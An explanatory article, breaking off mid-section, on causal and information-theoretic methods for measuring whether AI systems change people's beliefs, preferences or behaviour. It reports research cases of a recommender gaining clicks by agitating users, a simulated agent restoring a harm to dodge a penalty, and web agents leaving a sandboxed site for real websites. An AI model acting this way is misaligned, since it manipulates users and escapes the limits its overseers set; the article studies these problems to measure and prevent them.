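# Causal measures of AI influence on people

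## What does it mean to say that an AI's action changed a person?

Causal measures of AI influence are formal methods for determining whether an AI system's actions changed what a person believes, wants or does, and by how much. The systems range from recommenders, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, to chatbots that talk with the same person for months. The methods draw on causal modelling, a field that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to build, and on the theory of machines that learn from rewards. There are two main frameworks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for a system's decision and the utility it pursues. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models longer interactions in which the person's standards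 of judgement can change.

Influence is the difference a system's actions make to a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, compared with a stated baseline such as an inactive system or a human editor. The term does not imply blame. For example, an app that teaches someone Spanish influences them in a way they wanted when they installed it.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Consider a recommender that picks posts for its users. The operator keeps a log of which post each user saw and, from a short survey, whether the user was agitated afterwards. Of the users who saw a political post, 70% were agitated. Of those who saw an apolitical post, 20% were. (The figures in this example are fictional, here and wherever it returns.)

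The recommender chose posts based on what it had already learned about each user, not at random, so people who were already agitated about politics got more political posts. A correlation between political posts and agitation therefore doesn't show that the posts caused the agitation.

This can explain the whole pattern. Suppose that of 140 users, 70 are hot-tempered and 70 are placid. On any given day, a hot-tempered user has an 80% chance of being agitated and a placid user has a 10% chance, and posts don't affect these chances. The recommender shows political posts to 60 of the hot-tempered users and 10 of the placid ones. Of those 70 people, 48 + 1 = 49 will be agitated on average, or 70%. Of the 70 who see apolitical posts, 8 + 6 = 14 will be agitated on average, or 20%. The log matches the one above exactly, even though the posts had no influence.

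Statisticians call this confounding. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes unobserved confounding as a case where an unmeasured feature affects both the treatment (here, the post) and the outcome (the agitation). In recommender systems, the confounder is usually the user's existing taste. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes how a user's preferences affect both what the system recommends, through the user's past clicks, and what the user does next. Engineers then retrain the system on that behaviour, which makes it even harder to tell taste from the effect of earlier recommendations. Confounding can also hide influence. If a recommender sent political posts mostly to placid users, the log might show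 no link between the posts and agitation even if the posts did agitate those users.

Merkov and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue that confounding can affect even a platform that can record everything its recommender took into account. Common practices such as feature engineering (condensing raw data into a few chosen inputs), A/B testing and splitting a system into separate modules all cause engineers to ignore features that they recorded, and an ignored feature confounds just as an unmeasured one does. They support this with simulations, which are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how often it occurs in live systems.

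This difficulty also affects people who are not worried about manipulation. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) points out that the everyday task of predicting how a user would rate a film "if he or she saw it" means predicting what would happen if someone made the user watch it. We cannot answer that question directly from the ratings of people who chose their own films.

### Models and interventions

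The two explanations of the log come apart when somebody outside the system reaches in and chooses the post. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, build their definition of a cause on this: event A causes event B if an intervention from outside that changes A would also bring about a change in B. Making that exact takes a structural causal model, which has four ingredients in the version that Everitt and colleagues take from Pearl:

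- variables of interest, such as the post and the user's mood
- background factors, which stand for everything the model leaves out
- one function per variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and its own background factor
- a probability distribution over the background factors, which are independent of one another

The functions must not make any variable depend on itself, either directly or through other variables. Only the background factors are random, so their values determine the values of all the other variables in the model.

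The post example has three variables. D is the post, political or apolitical. O is the user's state after seeing it, agitated or calm. U is whether the user clicks. The post affects the user's state, and the post and the state together affect the click. Everitt and colleagues use a model of the same shape, with the user's opinion in the middle. The probabilities are these:

| Post | Chance that the user becomes agitated | Chance of a click if agitated | Chance of a click if calm |
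|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

We can turn the first column into a function by giving each user a background number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After a political post, a user becomes agitated if their number is below 0.7. After an apolitical post, a user becomes agitated only if it is below 0.2. A second, independent number determines clicks in the same way. If the recommender assigns posts independently of these numbers, the model produces the same log as before, with 70% of users agitated after a political post and 20% after an apolitical one, but now the posts cause the difference.

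An intervention, such as do(D = political), replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. This removes any tendency the recommender had to match posts to users, because that tendency was part of the replaced function. The value that O then takes, written O(political), is a potential outcome, which Everitt and colleagues call a potential response. The chance of agitation is 0.7 under do(D = political) and 0.2 under do(D = apolitical), so the average effect of the political post on agitation, relative to the apolitical post, is 0.5.

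If we intervene in the world of the 140 users and give all of them political posts, 56 + 7 = 63 will be agitated on average, the same number as if we give all of them apolitical posts. The same log is therefore compatible with an effect of 0.5 and with no effect. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, makes the general point that the joint probabilities of a set of variables do not determine what an intervention would do, because they leave open which variable's mechanism the intervention should replace. The missing information has to come from knowledge of the causal structure or from an experiment, such as tossing a coin to decide who sees which posts.

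A reply in the discussion beneath that essay says that talk of interventions makes sense only if each variable comes with a well-defined operation for setting it. Setting a post is easier than setting a mood, because one could calm a user with good news, a walk or a week away from the site, and each of these might affect clicking differently. "Agitated" and "calm" are usable variables only to the extent that such differences don't matter for the question being asked.

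### The same person, had things been different

An average effect does not show what happened to any one user. Suppose Ana saw a political post and became agitated. Whether she would have stayed calm after an apolitical post is a counterfactual question. It concerns the same person, with the same background factors, in a world that differs by one intervention. Hammond and colleagues compute counterfactuals in three steps, applied to Ana below.

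1. Update the background. She became agitated after a political post, so her number lies below 0.7.
2. Intervene. Set the post to apolitical and keep her number as it is.
3. Predict. She is agitated only if her number is below 0.2. Numbers between 0.2 and 0.7 leave her calm, and they make up 5/7 of the possible range.

So the chance that the political post made the difference for Ana is about 71%. That figure depends on the functions, which the table does not determine. If apolitical posts instead agitated the users whose number is above 0.8, a fifth of users would still become agitated after an apolitical post. Every average in the table would stay the same, and no experiment on posts and moods could distinguish the two models. But nobody agitated by a political post would also be agitated by an apolitical one, so the chance for Ana would rise to 100%.

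The two models also differ in how the effect varies among users. In the first, the political post, compared with the apolitical one, agitates half of users and makes no difference to the rest. In the second, it agitates 70%, calms 20% and leaves 10% unchanged. The average effect is 0.5 in both. For this reason, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes the average effect from the effect for one realisation of the background noise. It adds that nobody can directly verify a counterfactual estimate, since the alternative never took place. Hammond and colleagues say the main drawback of structural causal models is that they need deterministic functions, which are often hard to establish in practice.

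The experiment still shows that Ana's chance is at least 5/7 under any model that fits the 0.7 and the 0.2, because at most 20 of every 70 people who are agitated after seeing political posts would have been agitated anyway. An experiment can support a firm number for the population, but only a range for an individual. Claiming that a particular post changed a particular person requires a further assumption.

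### One route at a time

A user may click on a post because the topic interests them, or because the post agitates them and agitation makes them click more. Telling these apart requires a nested counterfactual, in which the outcome of one hypothetical becomes the input to another.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows how to isolate a decision's effect through one variable, using the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test scores both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can ask what the scores would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been had the lecture gone online. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes the same idea using two copies of the decision, one that affects the world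 only through the chosen variable and one that acts through everything else.

For the post example, let the first copy be apolitical and the second political. The user sees a political post, but in the mood that an apolitical post would have produced. In symbols this is U(political, O(apolitical)), and its expected value is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The 0.2 and 0.8 are the chances that a user is agitated or calm after an apolitical post, and the 0.9 and 0.3 are the chances that an agitated or calm user clicks on a political one. Choosing posts alone can't create this situation, because showing a real user a political post also affects their mood. The calculation is valid because, in the model, the background factor for clicks is independent of the one for moods. If irritable people were also more eager to click for some reason outside the model, 0.42 would be wrong.

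### What the system is trained to do

In practice, a recommender chooses D. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. A policy may involve chance, and it may treat different users differently. Given a fixed policy, D has a function, as the other variables do, and all the tools above apply.

Training adjusts the policy to raise some number. In the one-decision models of Everitt and colleagues, that number is the utility, and an optimal policy maximizes its expected value. Carroll and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which a system acts over many steps and receives a reward at each. The usual goal there is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The post example has one post and one possible click, so reward and utility are both 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

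The expected number of clicks from each post follows from the table:

- political: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72
- apolitical: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46

A system that maximises clicks therefore posts politics, which agitates users even though its designers never asked for that. The word "agitation" need not appear anywhere in its code or data.

The nested counterfactual shows where the gain comes from. If the user's mood is held at what an apolitical post would have produced, the political post earns 0.42 clicks, less than the apolitical post's 0.46. Calm users prefer the apolitical post, so the political post wins only because it leaves fewer users calm. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* describes the same pattern, in which a recommender that aims at engagement can get more of it by influencing the user's preferences and mood. A real recommender might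 not learn this policy, since "optimal" describes the best policy in the model and actual training can stop well short of it.

### Five questions

The claim that a recommender manipulates its users combines several claims. In an introduction to a series of essays on causality and AI safety, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues treat influence, intention, harm and manipulation as separate concepts that all rest on causal ones. It helps to split the claim into five questions, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

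**Did influence occur?** An AI's action influenced a person if the person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour would have been different under the baseline. It can influence one of these without influencing another. In the simulations of Chaney and colleagues, recommenders make users' behaviour more alike even though users' tastes are fixed by assumption. Influence can also be very small. A post that raises the chance of agitation from 0.200 to 0.201 has still influenced its readers.

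In the post example, the influence on agitation is 0.5 on average, measured against the apolitical post. An influence can be large without affecting the AI's reward. For example, a recommender rewarded only for loading speed might favour political posts because they load faster, and agitate half its users as a result. Everitt and colleagues treat such side effects separately, noting that every optimal policy may change a variable in a particular way even when that variable has no bearing on utility.

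In the post example, the AI was rewarded for agitating the person, because agitation raises clicks. But a reward for a change does not show that the AI intended it. On its first day, a recommender trained on clicks still chooses posts at random. It gets more reward when a political post agitates someone, but it did not choose the post for that reason.

**Was it intended?** Roughly, an influence is intended if the system chose its action for the sake of the change in the person. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* draws a related distinction between a system that does not intend to affect some state, but may still change it by accident, and a system that tries to leave that state unaffected. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists honesty, deception and manipulation among the notions researchers have since defined with models of this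 family. An intended influence may be unacceptable, as when a system picks political posts because they agitate users who never agreed to it, or welcome, as when a tutoring program tries to correct a pupil's mistake.

**Was it acceptable?** Mathematics may not be able to answer this question. Carroll and colleagues present a toy case in which an AI system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist, who then approves of the content that converted him. They observe that the influence can look desirable if the story is changed and the mathematics is kept the same. Acceptability also doesn't depend on the fourth question, since people can reasonably object to a large change in their mood that no system intended.

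## Compared with what?

So far, the post example has compared political posts with apolitical ones, which gave an average effect of 0.5 on agitation, or 50 percentage points. But the recommender could also have shown no posts. Suppose 30% of users would be agitated anyway, because of traffic or a bad day at work. Compared with an empty feed, political posts increase agitation by 40 points and apolitical posts reduce it by 10. Or suppose a human editor chose the posts before the recommender replaced her, and 50% of users were agitated after seeing her feed. Compared with her feed, political posts increase agitation by 20 points and apolitical posts reduce it by 30.

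| Baseline | Users agitated under it | Effect of political posts | Effect of apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts only | 20% | +50 | 0 |
| No posts | 30% | +40 | −10 |
| Random feed, half political | 45% | +25 | −25 |
| Human editor | 50% | +20 | −30 |
| Previous recommender, four-fifths political | 60% | +10 | −40 |

The users react in the same way in every row, and the gap between the two kinds of post stays at 50 points because a new baseline shifts both figures by the same amount. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't affect which post leaves more people agitated, but it does affect which post influences people more. Compared with an empty feed, the political post makes the bigger difference (40 points versus 10), while compared with the editor, the apolitical post does (30 points versus 20).

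Carroll and colleagues hold that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person must specify a baseline for comparison. Their baseline is how the person would have changed without the system. Defining it exactly requires a model in which people can change.

### A model of a person who can change

An ordinary MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the person. It has five parts:

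- S, the states of the outside world, such as what is on the screen
- Θ (theta), the cognitive states the person can be in
- A, the actions open to the AI system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, if the system takes action a when the world is in s and the person in θ
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state, each of which scores any step as a person in that cognitive state would

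The transition function updates the world and the person together, so one action can change both. Each step has one score from each cognitive state, including states the person isn't in at the time.

The paper's main example is the case of Bob, whose cognitive state can be "natural" or "influenced". At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, whichever state he was in before. The outside world has only one state, so we can ignore it. The rewards are:

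| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to every step, whatever state Bob is in at the time. Natural Bob gives −100 to conspiracy content even in a future where he has come to love it, so the best policy under the first row is never to show it. Influenced Bob wants the content even in a future where he has lost interest, so the best policy under the second row is always to show it.

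One could try to avoid the new formalism by treating Bob's mind as part of the world and using an ordinary MDP with a single reward function. The most straightforward reading of such a model would score each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Natural Bob's opinion of the later steps would then not count. Carroll and colleagues want to count it because what people think in advance about being happily manipulated may be important.

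### Natural evolution and departures from it

Fix a number of steps, H. Any policy then produces a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁ and so on. The natural reward evolution (Definition 5 in the paper) is the distribution that results from the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system always takes a "do nothing" action. A policy π influences the reward (Definition 6) if it produces any other distribution:

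P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

"Reward" here means the person's reward function, the standard by which they judge, not the score the system collects. This test depends only on the sequence of cognitive states, so the numbers in Bob's table don't affect it.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. If a system does nothing, his states over three steps are natural, natural, natural. If it shows him one conspiracy theory and then stops, they are natural, influenced, natural. In the second case the system has influenced him, even though he ends in the state he started in.

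Now suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. If the system did nothing, he would return to his natural state after one step. If it keeps feeding him conspiracy theories, he stays in the influenced state throughout. The system has influenced Bob even though his views never change, because they would have changed without it. A survey of his views before and after would show no difference.

The printed definition has a small error. The sequence stops at θ_{H−1}, but the system's last action affects θ_H. Under a literal reading, a system that acts only once could never influence anyone. But the paper discusses clickbait that influences people within a single step, so the sequence should presumably end at θ_H.

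A setting is uninfluenceable (Definition 12) if every policy produces the natural evolution. People may still change a great deal in such a setting, but the system's actions don't affect how they change. Any model with only one cognitive state, such as an ordinary MDP, is uninfluenceable. So an engineer who gives each user one fixed reward function has ruled out influence before looking at any data. Bob's setting is influenceable, but a system that always does nothing there doesn't influence anyone.

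### Three weaknesses

The definition gives only a yes or a no, so a recommender that converts one user in a million gets the same answer as one that converts half a country. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write that any recommender policy will have some influence on users' preferences. If so, the answer for real recommenders will nearly always be yes. Comparing them requires a measure of distance between the two distributions, which the definition doesn't include.

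Under the definition, a system can also have no influence even when it has changed many people, because the definition compares distributions rather than individuals. For example, a recommender might show political posts to a random fifth of users and apolitical posts to the rest. It would agitate 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% of users, the same share as an empty feed. If all the users started out alike, the two distributions match, so the recommender had no influence by this definition.

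Suppose each user has a background number between 0 and 1, as before, and users below 0.3 are agitated when they see no posts. A political post agitates those between 0.3 and 0.7. A fifth of users see one, and 40% of them are in that range, so it agitates 8% of all users. An apolitical post calms those between 0.2 and 0.3. The other four-fifths see one, and 10% of them are in that range, which is again 8% of all users. In this model the recommender changes the mood of 16% of its users, but the total number of agitated users is the same as if nobody had seen a post.

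In an extreme case, a system reverses the preference that each voter in an undecided group would otherwise have formed. If half would have come to favour one party and half the other, the split is still even, although every voter's preference has changed. The definition can detect the change if the voters start out with different leanings. If half already lean left and half right, and the system swaps them, then "left, left" becomes "left, right" and the distribution over sequences changes.

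*Reward function learning the learning process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a related example about what a robot learns rather than what a person wants. The robot can find out whether to cook or wash by asking an adult, who has an opinion, or an infant, who answers at random. If the adult is as likely to favour cooking as washing, the expected answer is the same whichever one the robot asks. But the actual answer may differ, so the robot can still manipulate the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

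A counterfactual question about each person would catch these cases, but, as with Ana, no experiment could fully answer it. A DR-MDP has only transition probabilities, so it can't express such a question until someone adds functions and background factors. Carroll and colleagues' definition misses some changes, but a randomised experiment could test it, at least where researchers can observe the cognitive states.

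Finally, many deployed systems have no "do nothing" action. A chatbot that stays silent when someone asks for help still affects that person, and a feed has to put some post first. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because they expect that a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If the baseline were a blank page, the news itself might count as influence.

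*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of inaction, a system that nobody ever switched on and one that runs but always takes a null action. It's hard to see a difference between them for a robot near a vase, but there may well be one for people. Someone whose assistant has gone quiet may wait for it or worry about it, while someone who never had an assistant asks a friend.

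### Other baselines

The same problem arises in research on algorithmic amplification, which studies how much more reach a platform's ranking gives some content than it would otherwise have. Carroll and colleagues list the baselines researchers have used: a reverse chronological feed (which may be the most common), another recommender, no platform at all, and random recommendations. They note that the right choice is still in dispute.

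In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask how preferences would develop in an ideal, "omniscient" user, who could take in all the available content directly and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they use random recommendations as a substitute, on the grounds that these at least remove the system's own agency.

They tried this on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle and began near 130 degrees. A recommender trained for long-run engagement drove preferences towards one spot. A recommender trained only for immediate engagement did the same, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed spread out but drifted the other way.

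Each recommender was scored by how engaging the items its users chose would have been under the preferences those users would have developed with random recommendations. The long-run recommender got more actual engagement than the short-run one (7.49 against 5.71) but a lower score (−1.09 against 2.01). With the users' initial preferences as the baseline instead, the scores were −0.08 and 1.99.

So two quite different baselines ranked the recommenders in the same order, which is mild evidence that the choice of baseline won't always decide the result. But the researchers designed the users and chose a setting in which shifting preferences would be rewarded.

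A random feed isn't neutral either, because it reflects the platform's mix of content. The random feed in the table drew on content that was half political, and it agitated 45% of users. If four-fifths of the content were political, it would agitate 60%.

A company deciding whether to release an update will usually compare it with the current version. This is practical because both versions exist and the company can assign users to them at random. But the comparison can't detect any influence that the two versions share. If each of ten updates adds 2 points of agitation, each looks harmless, but users end up 20 points more agitated than under the original version.

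A human editor is the right comparison for a publisher thinking of replacing one with a recommender. But editors influence readers too, so a recommender that has the same effect as the editor may still change readers a lot.

### When the baseline becomes a training target

Research on side effects shows what can go wrong when designers use a baseline to train a system and not just to describe it. Krakovna and colleagues study simulated agents that lose reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a baseline. The agent receives

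r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d is a measure of the distance from it, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world at the start. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. A chatbot with this kind of penalty would lose reward whenever its user changed their mind, even if the cause was a good book, and could gain by preventing the change. In their 2022 recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline for much the same reason, since they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are.

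The inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another problem. In a second environment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Similarly, a tutoring program could earn its reward for teaching a pupil algebra and then reduce its penalty by getting the pupil to forget it.

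This is a fault in the penalty, not in the measurement. An observer who only wants to know what the agent did can use the inaction baseline and correctly conclude that the agent saved the vase. Someone can therefore accept inaction as a baseline for measuring influence and still refuse to train on it.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a third option, stepwise inaction. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step alone, given its earlier actions. The penalty for moving the vase then applies only once, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. The baseline is also meant to account for how other agents, such as humans, respond to what the agent has done.

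Krakovna and colleagues point out that a plain stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They propose simulating both branches forward with the agent inactive and comparing how they unfold.

In a long conversation, stepwise inaction isolates the effect of the latest message on a person already partly shaped by the earlier ones. If one message permanently changes someone's mind, that message accounts for the whole change and later ones for none of it. This is useful for finding when influence happened, but much less useful for finding out what a year of conversations did to someone, because each day's comparison starts from a person the system has already changed.

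### The defence of inaction

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but reply that the concept still helps in analysing AI systems in theory, and that other researchers have found ways to approximate it. Where inaction is especially hard to define, they think designers should be more cautious about influence.

The reply about theory seems right, because the test for influence works with any reference policy, not just an idle one. We could replace π_noop with the editor's policy without changing the mathematics, as long as her choices are among the system's available actions. The word "natural" would no longer fit, but it was never meant as praise. The paper says that natural evolution is not guaranteed to be "perfect", and a person may develop a gambling habit without any influence from an AI system.

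The call for caution is sensible when nobody knows how a system affects people, but the difficulty of defining inaction is not evidence that the system has large effects. For example, a program that suggests chess moves has no obvious way to do nothing while someone is using it, yet it probably changes its users very little outside chess.

### What counts as part of the person

The test for influence checks only θ, so the result depends on what the modeller includes in it. For Carroll and colleagues, a cognitive state covers anything inside a person that affects how they evaluate what the system does. In an appendix, they tie this to a procedure that uses the best available technique for learning a reward function from someone's feedback to find out how that person would currently judge every possible step. The output is the person's reward function in their current cognitive state. We would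 expect a different output if we repeated the procedure 80 years later.

These techniques can't cleanly separate preferences from everything else. They may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who breaks a vow not to eat doughnuts "prefers" them. The paper therefore refers to cognitive states rather than preferences.

Under the broad definition, a person's reward function changes when they stop wanting breakfast because they have just eaten it, or when they change their mind because they have learned a fact. Carroll and colleagues find this odd, but excluding such cases would require a technique that can tell them apart from changes in preference. They doubt that anyone will be able to do this fully, so they leave the matter open.

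This affects what counts as influence. Suppose an assistant tells its user that a restaurant has closed, and the user no longer wants to book a table there. If beliefs are part of θ, the assistant has influenced the user, whether or not the report is true. If the modeller instead treats beliefs as part of the outside state s, the report doesn't count as influence in either case. Carroll and colleagues add that treating beliefs separately still requires a value judgement. The designer would want to stop the system from gaining by making someone's beliefs worse, perhaps by scoring each step as a person with correct beliefs would.

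θ does not include behaviour. One of the paper's examples adapts the cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot and a human player make soup together. The player can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, which requires a plate. θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the player's taste for handling onions over plates. Each onion the player handles moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate halves it, because people come to enjoy what they do. If the robot blocks the plates, a player who cares about the score will eventually handle onions instead. If θ starts at 0, it rises to 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two.

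The robot changes the player's preferences here only because it first changes what the player does. If preferences were fixed, as in the simulations of Chaney and colleagues, the robot could make the player do a different job for the whole game and θ would never change. Under the DR-MDP definition, the robot would have no influence. Measuring influence on what people buy or how they vote therefore requires comparing behaviour as well as preferences.

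If each person had one true reward function, an apparent change in θ would only reflect errors in reading it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, and argue that we couldn't find it even if it did. Finding it would require either a model that corrects for all of a person's biases, which earlier work has shown to be impossible to learn in general, or feedback from the person when fully informed, impartial and calm. In practice, we can only compare the outputs of imperfect learning techniques, and a difference between two outputs may reflect a change in what someone wants, what they believe or how they felt that day.

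## How large is the influence?

The test for influence gives only a yes or a no. To compare systems, we need a number for how much the outcomes under each one differ from those under the baseline. Several measures are possible, and they don't always rank two systems the same way.

The apolitical post is again the baseline. Let p be the distribution of moods after a political post (70% agitated, 30% calm), q the distribution after an apolitical post (20% agitated, 80% calm), and m their average (45% agitated, 55% calm).

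| Measure | Formula | Post example |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | p(agitated) − q(agitated) | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | half the sum of the absolute gaps between p and q | 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of political from apolitical | Σ p log₂(p/q) | 0.84 bits |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of apolitical from political | Σ q log₂(q/p) | 0.77 bits |
| Mutual information, both posts equally likely | average of Σ p log₂(p/m) and Σ q log₂(q/m) | 0.19 bits |

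### Distances between two distributions

The average effect is the only measure in the table with a sign. If we swapped the posts, it would be −0.5, while the total variation distance would still be 0.5. But we can only calculate the average effect for outcomes that we can put on a scale. We couldn't calculate it for which of five parties a user comes to support, for example.

Total variation distance works for any set of outcomes. It is the largest difference between any event's probability after one post and its probability after the other. It also determines how well someone who sees only a user's mood can guess which of two equally likely posts caused it. At a distance of 0.5, the best guess is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

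The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence a user's mood provides, on average, about which post they saw. For users who saw the political post, it is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.8) = 1.265 − 0.425 = 0.84 bits in favor of the political post over the apolitical one. The divergence in the other direction averages over users who saw the apolitical post, so it has a different value.

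KL divergence can be tiny or infinite when the average effect is small. Suppose a milder post agitates 21% of users instead of 20%. The average effect is a fiftieth of what it was, but the divergence falls to 0.00045 bits, about 1,900 times less. On a platform with 100 million users, that one percentage point is a million people. But if apolitical posts never agitated anyone and political posts agitated one user in a million, the divergence of political from apolitical would be infinite.

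*Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes a concept in a question and uses KL divergence to measure how far a language model's distribution of answers moves. The paper notes that other distances would also fit, such as the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice matters for graded opinions. Imagine a post that moves every reader from 50 to exactly 51 on a 100-point scale. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite, because nobody would have been at 51 otherwise. A post that moves everyone to 100 gets the same two scores. The Wasserstein distance is 1 point for the first post and 50 for the second. (In experiments on people, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, similarly separate changing sides from changing how strongly one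 believes.)

### What a system does and what it could do

Mutual information measures how much knowing the post reduces our uncertainty about the mood. It can be badly misleading about influence when computed from a log. In the world of the 140 users, posts had no effect on anyone, but the log was identical, so the mutual information between post and mood was also 0.19 bits.

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by cutting the causal arrow it measures. It feeds the effect an independent random draw with the same overall frequencies as the cause, then takes the KL divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one. For the 140 users this gives zero, because random posts would leave every mood as it was. Where the post is the only cause of mood in the model, the measure equals the mutual information between post and mood.

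Their measure can also detect effects that cancel out. Suppose one post agitates every left-leaning user and calms every right-leaning one, a second post does the reverse, and the two groups are equally large. Half of users are agitated whichever post they see, so every measure in the table is zero. If the model includes each user's leaning, and the posts don't depend on it, the strength of the arrow is one bit. The size of an influence therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes, as did its existence in the example of the undecided voters.

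Mutual information also depends on how often the system takes each action. It is about 0.008 bits for a recommender that shows politics to 1% of its users. It is zero for the click-maximising recommender, which shows only politics, because a post that never varies can't explain any variation in mood. Yet that recommender leaves 70% of its users agitated. Mutual information in effect uses the system's own usual behaviour as the baseline, and a system that always does the same thing never departs from it.

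Channel capacity removes this dependence by using the mix of actions that maximizes mutual information. In the post example, the best mix is about 49% political and gives 0.191 bits, barely more than the even mix. Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the factual influence and channel capacity the potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because capacity can depend on actions the system hardly ever takes, for which there is little data. Capacity seems more relevant to an operator who worries about what a recommender might start doing, but measuring it requires experiments with posts the recommender doesn't currently show.

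Neither quantity measures which belief moved or whether the change was good. A chatbot that tells someone whether it is raining can transmit one bit, and so can a chatbot that determines whether they trust a vaccine. Computing a separate number for each belief would identify which ones moved, but deciding which beliefs matter is a value judgement.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a version of channel capacity for agents. It is the capacity between an agent's next n actions and the state of the world n steps later, so it measures how much the agent could control.

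Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate what they call effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the agent's current action and a later state under the agent's actual policy, averaged over the states it visits. In small puzzles, where they could compare this with the capacity, agents fell further short as the puzzles became more complex.

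Agents built on GPT-4o and other models of that generation were also tested on simulated websites. In three of four domains, agents with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). In another test, an agent had to find login details for a shop's administration page. Effective empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The negative value is a product of the estimation method. The measure therefore identified the moment when the agent gained access, without being given any information that logging in was important.

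Errors can also raise a model's score. One model scored high on a simulated copy of Reddit because 40% of its runs left the copy for real websites. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. If someone applied the same estimator to people, a chatbot that made bizarre remarks might score well simply because users reacted to each one differently.

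Song and colleagues say that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. In principle, one could replace the website's state with the user's cognitive state, but someone would have to measure it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) study the human's empowerment instead in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. In their model, a coding assistant suggests text that a programmer accepts or rejects, and the state is the text of the program. Control over a document is different from a change of mind, though much easier to observe.

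### Influence as a reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure of this kind to train artificial agents. The agents played two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which they collect apples and the group does badly if everyone is selfish. Agent k received αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game, α and β are weights, and c is k's causal influence on the other agents:

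c = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

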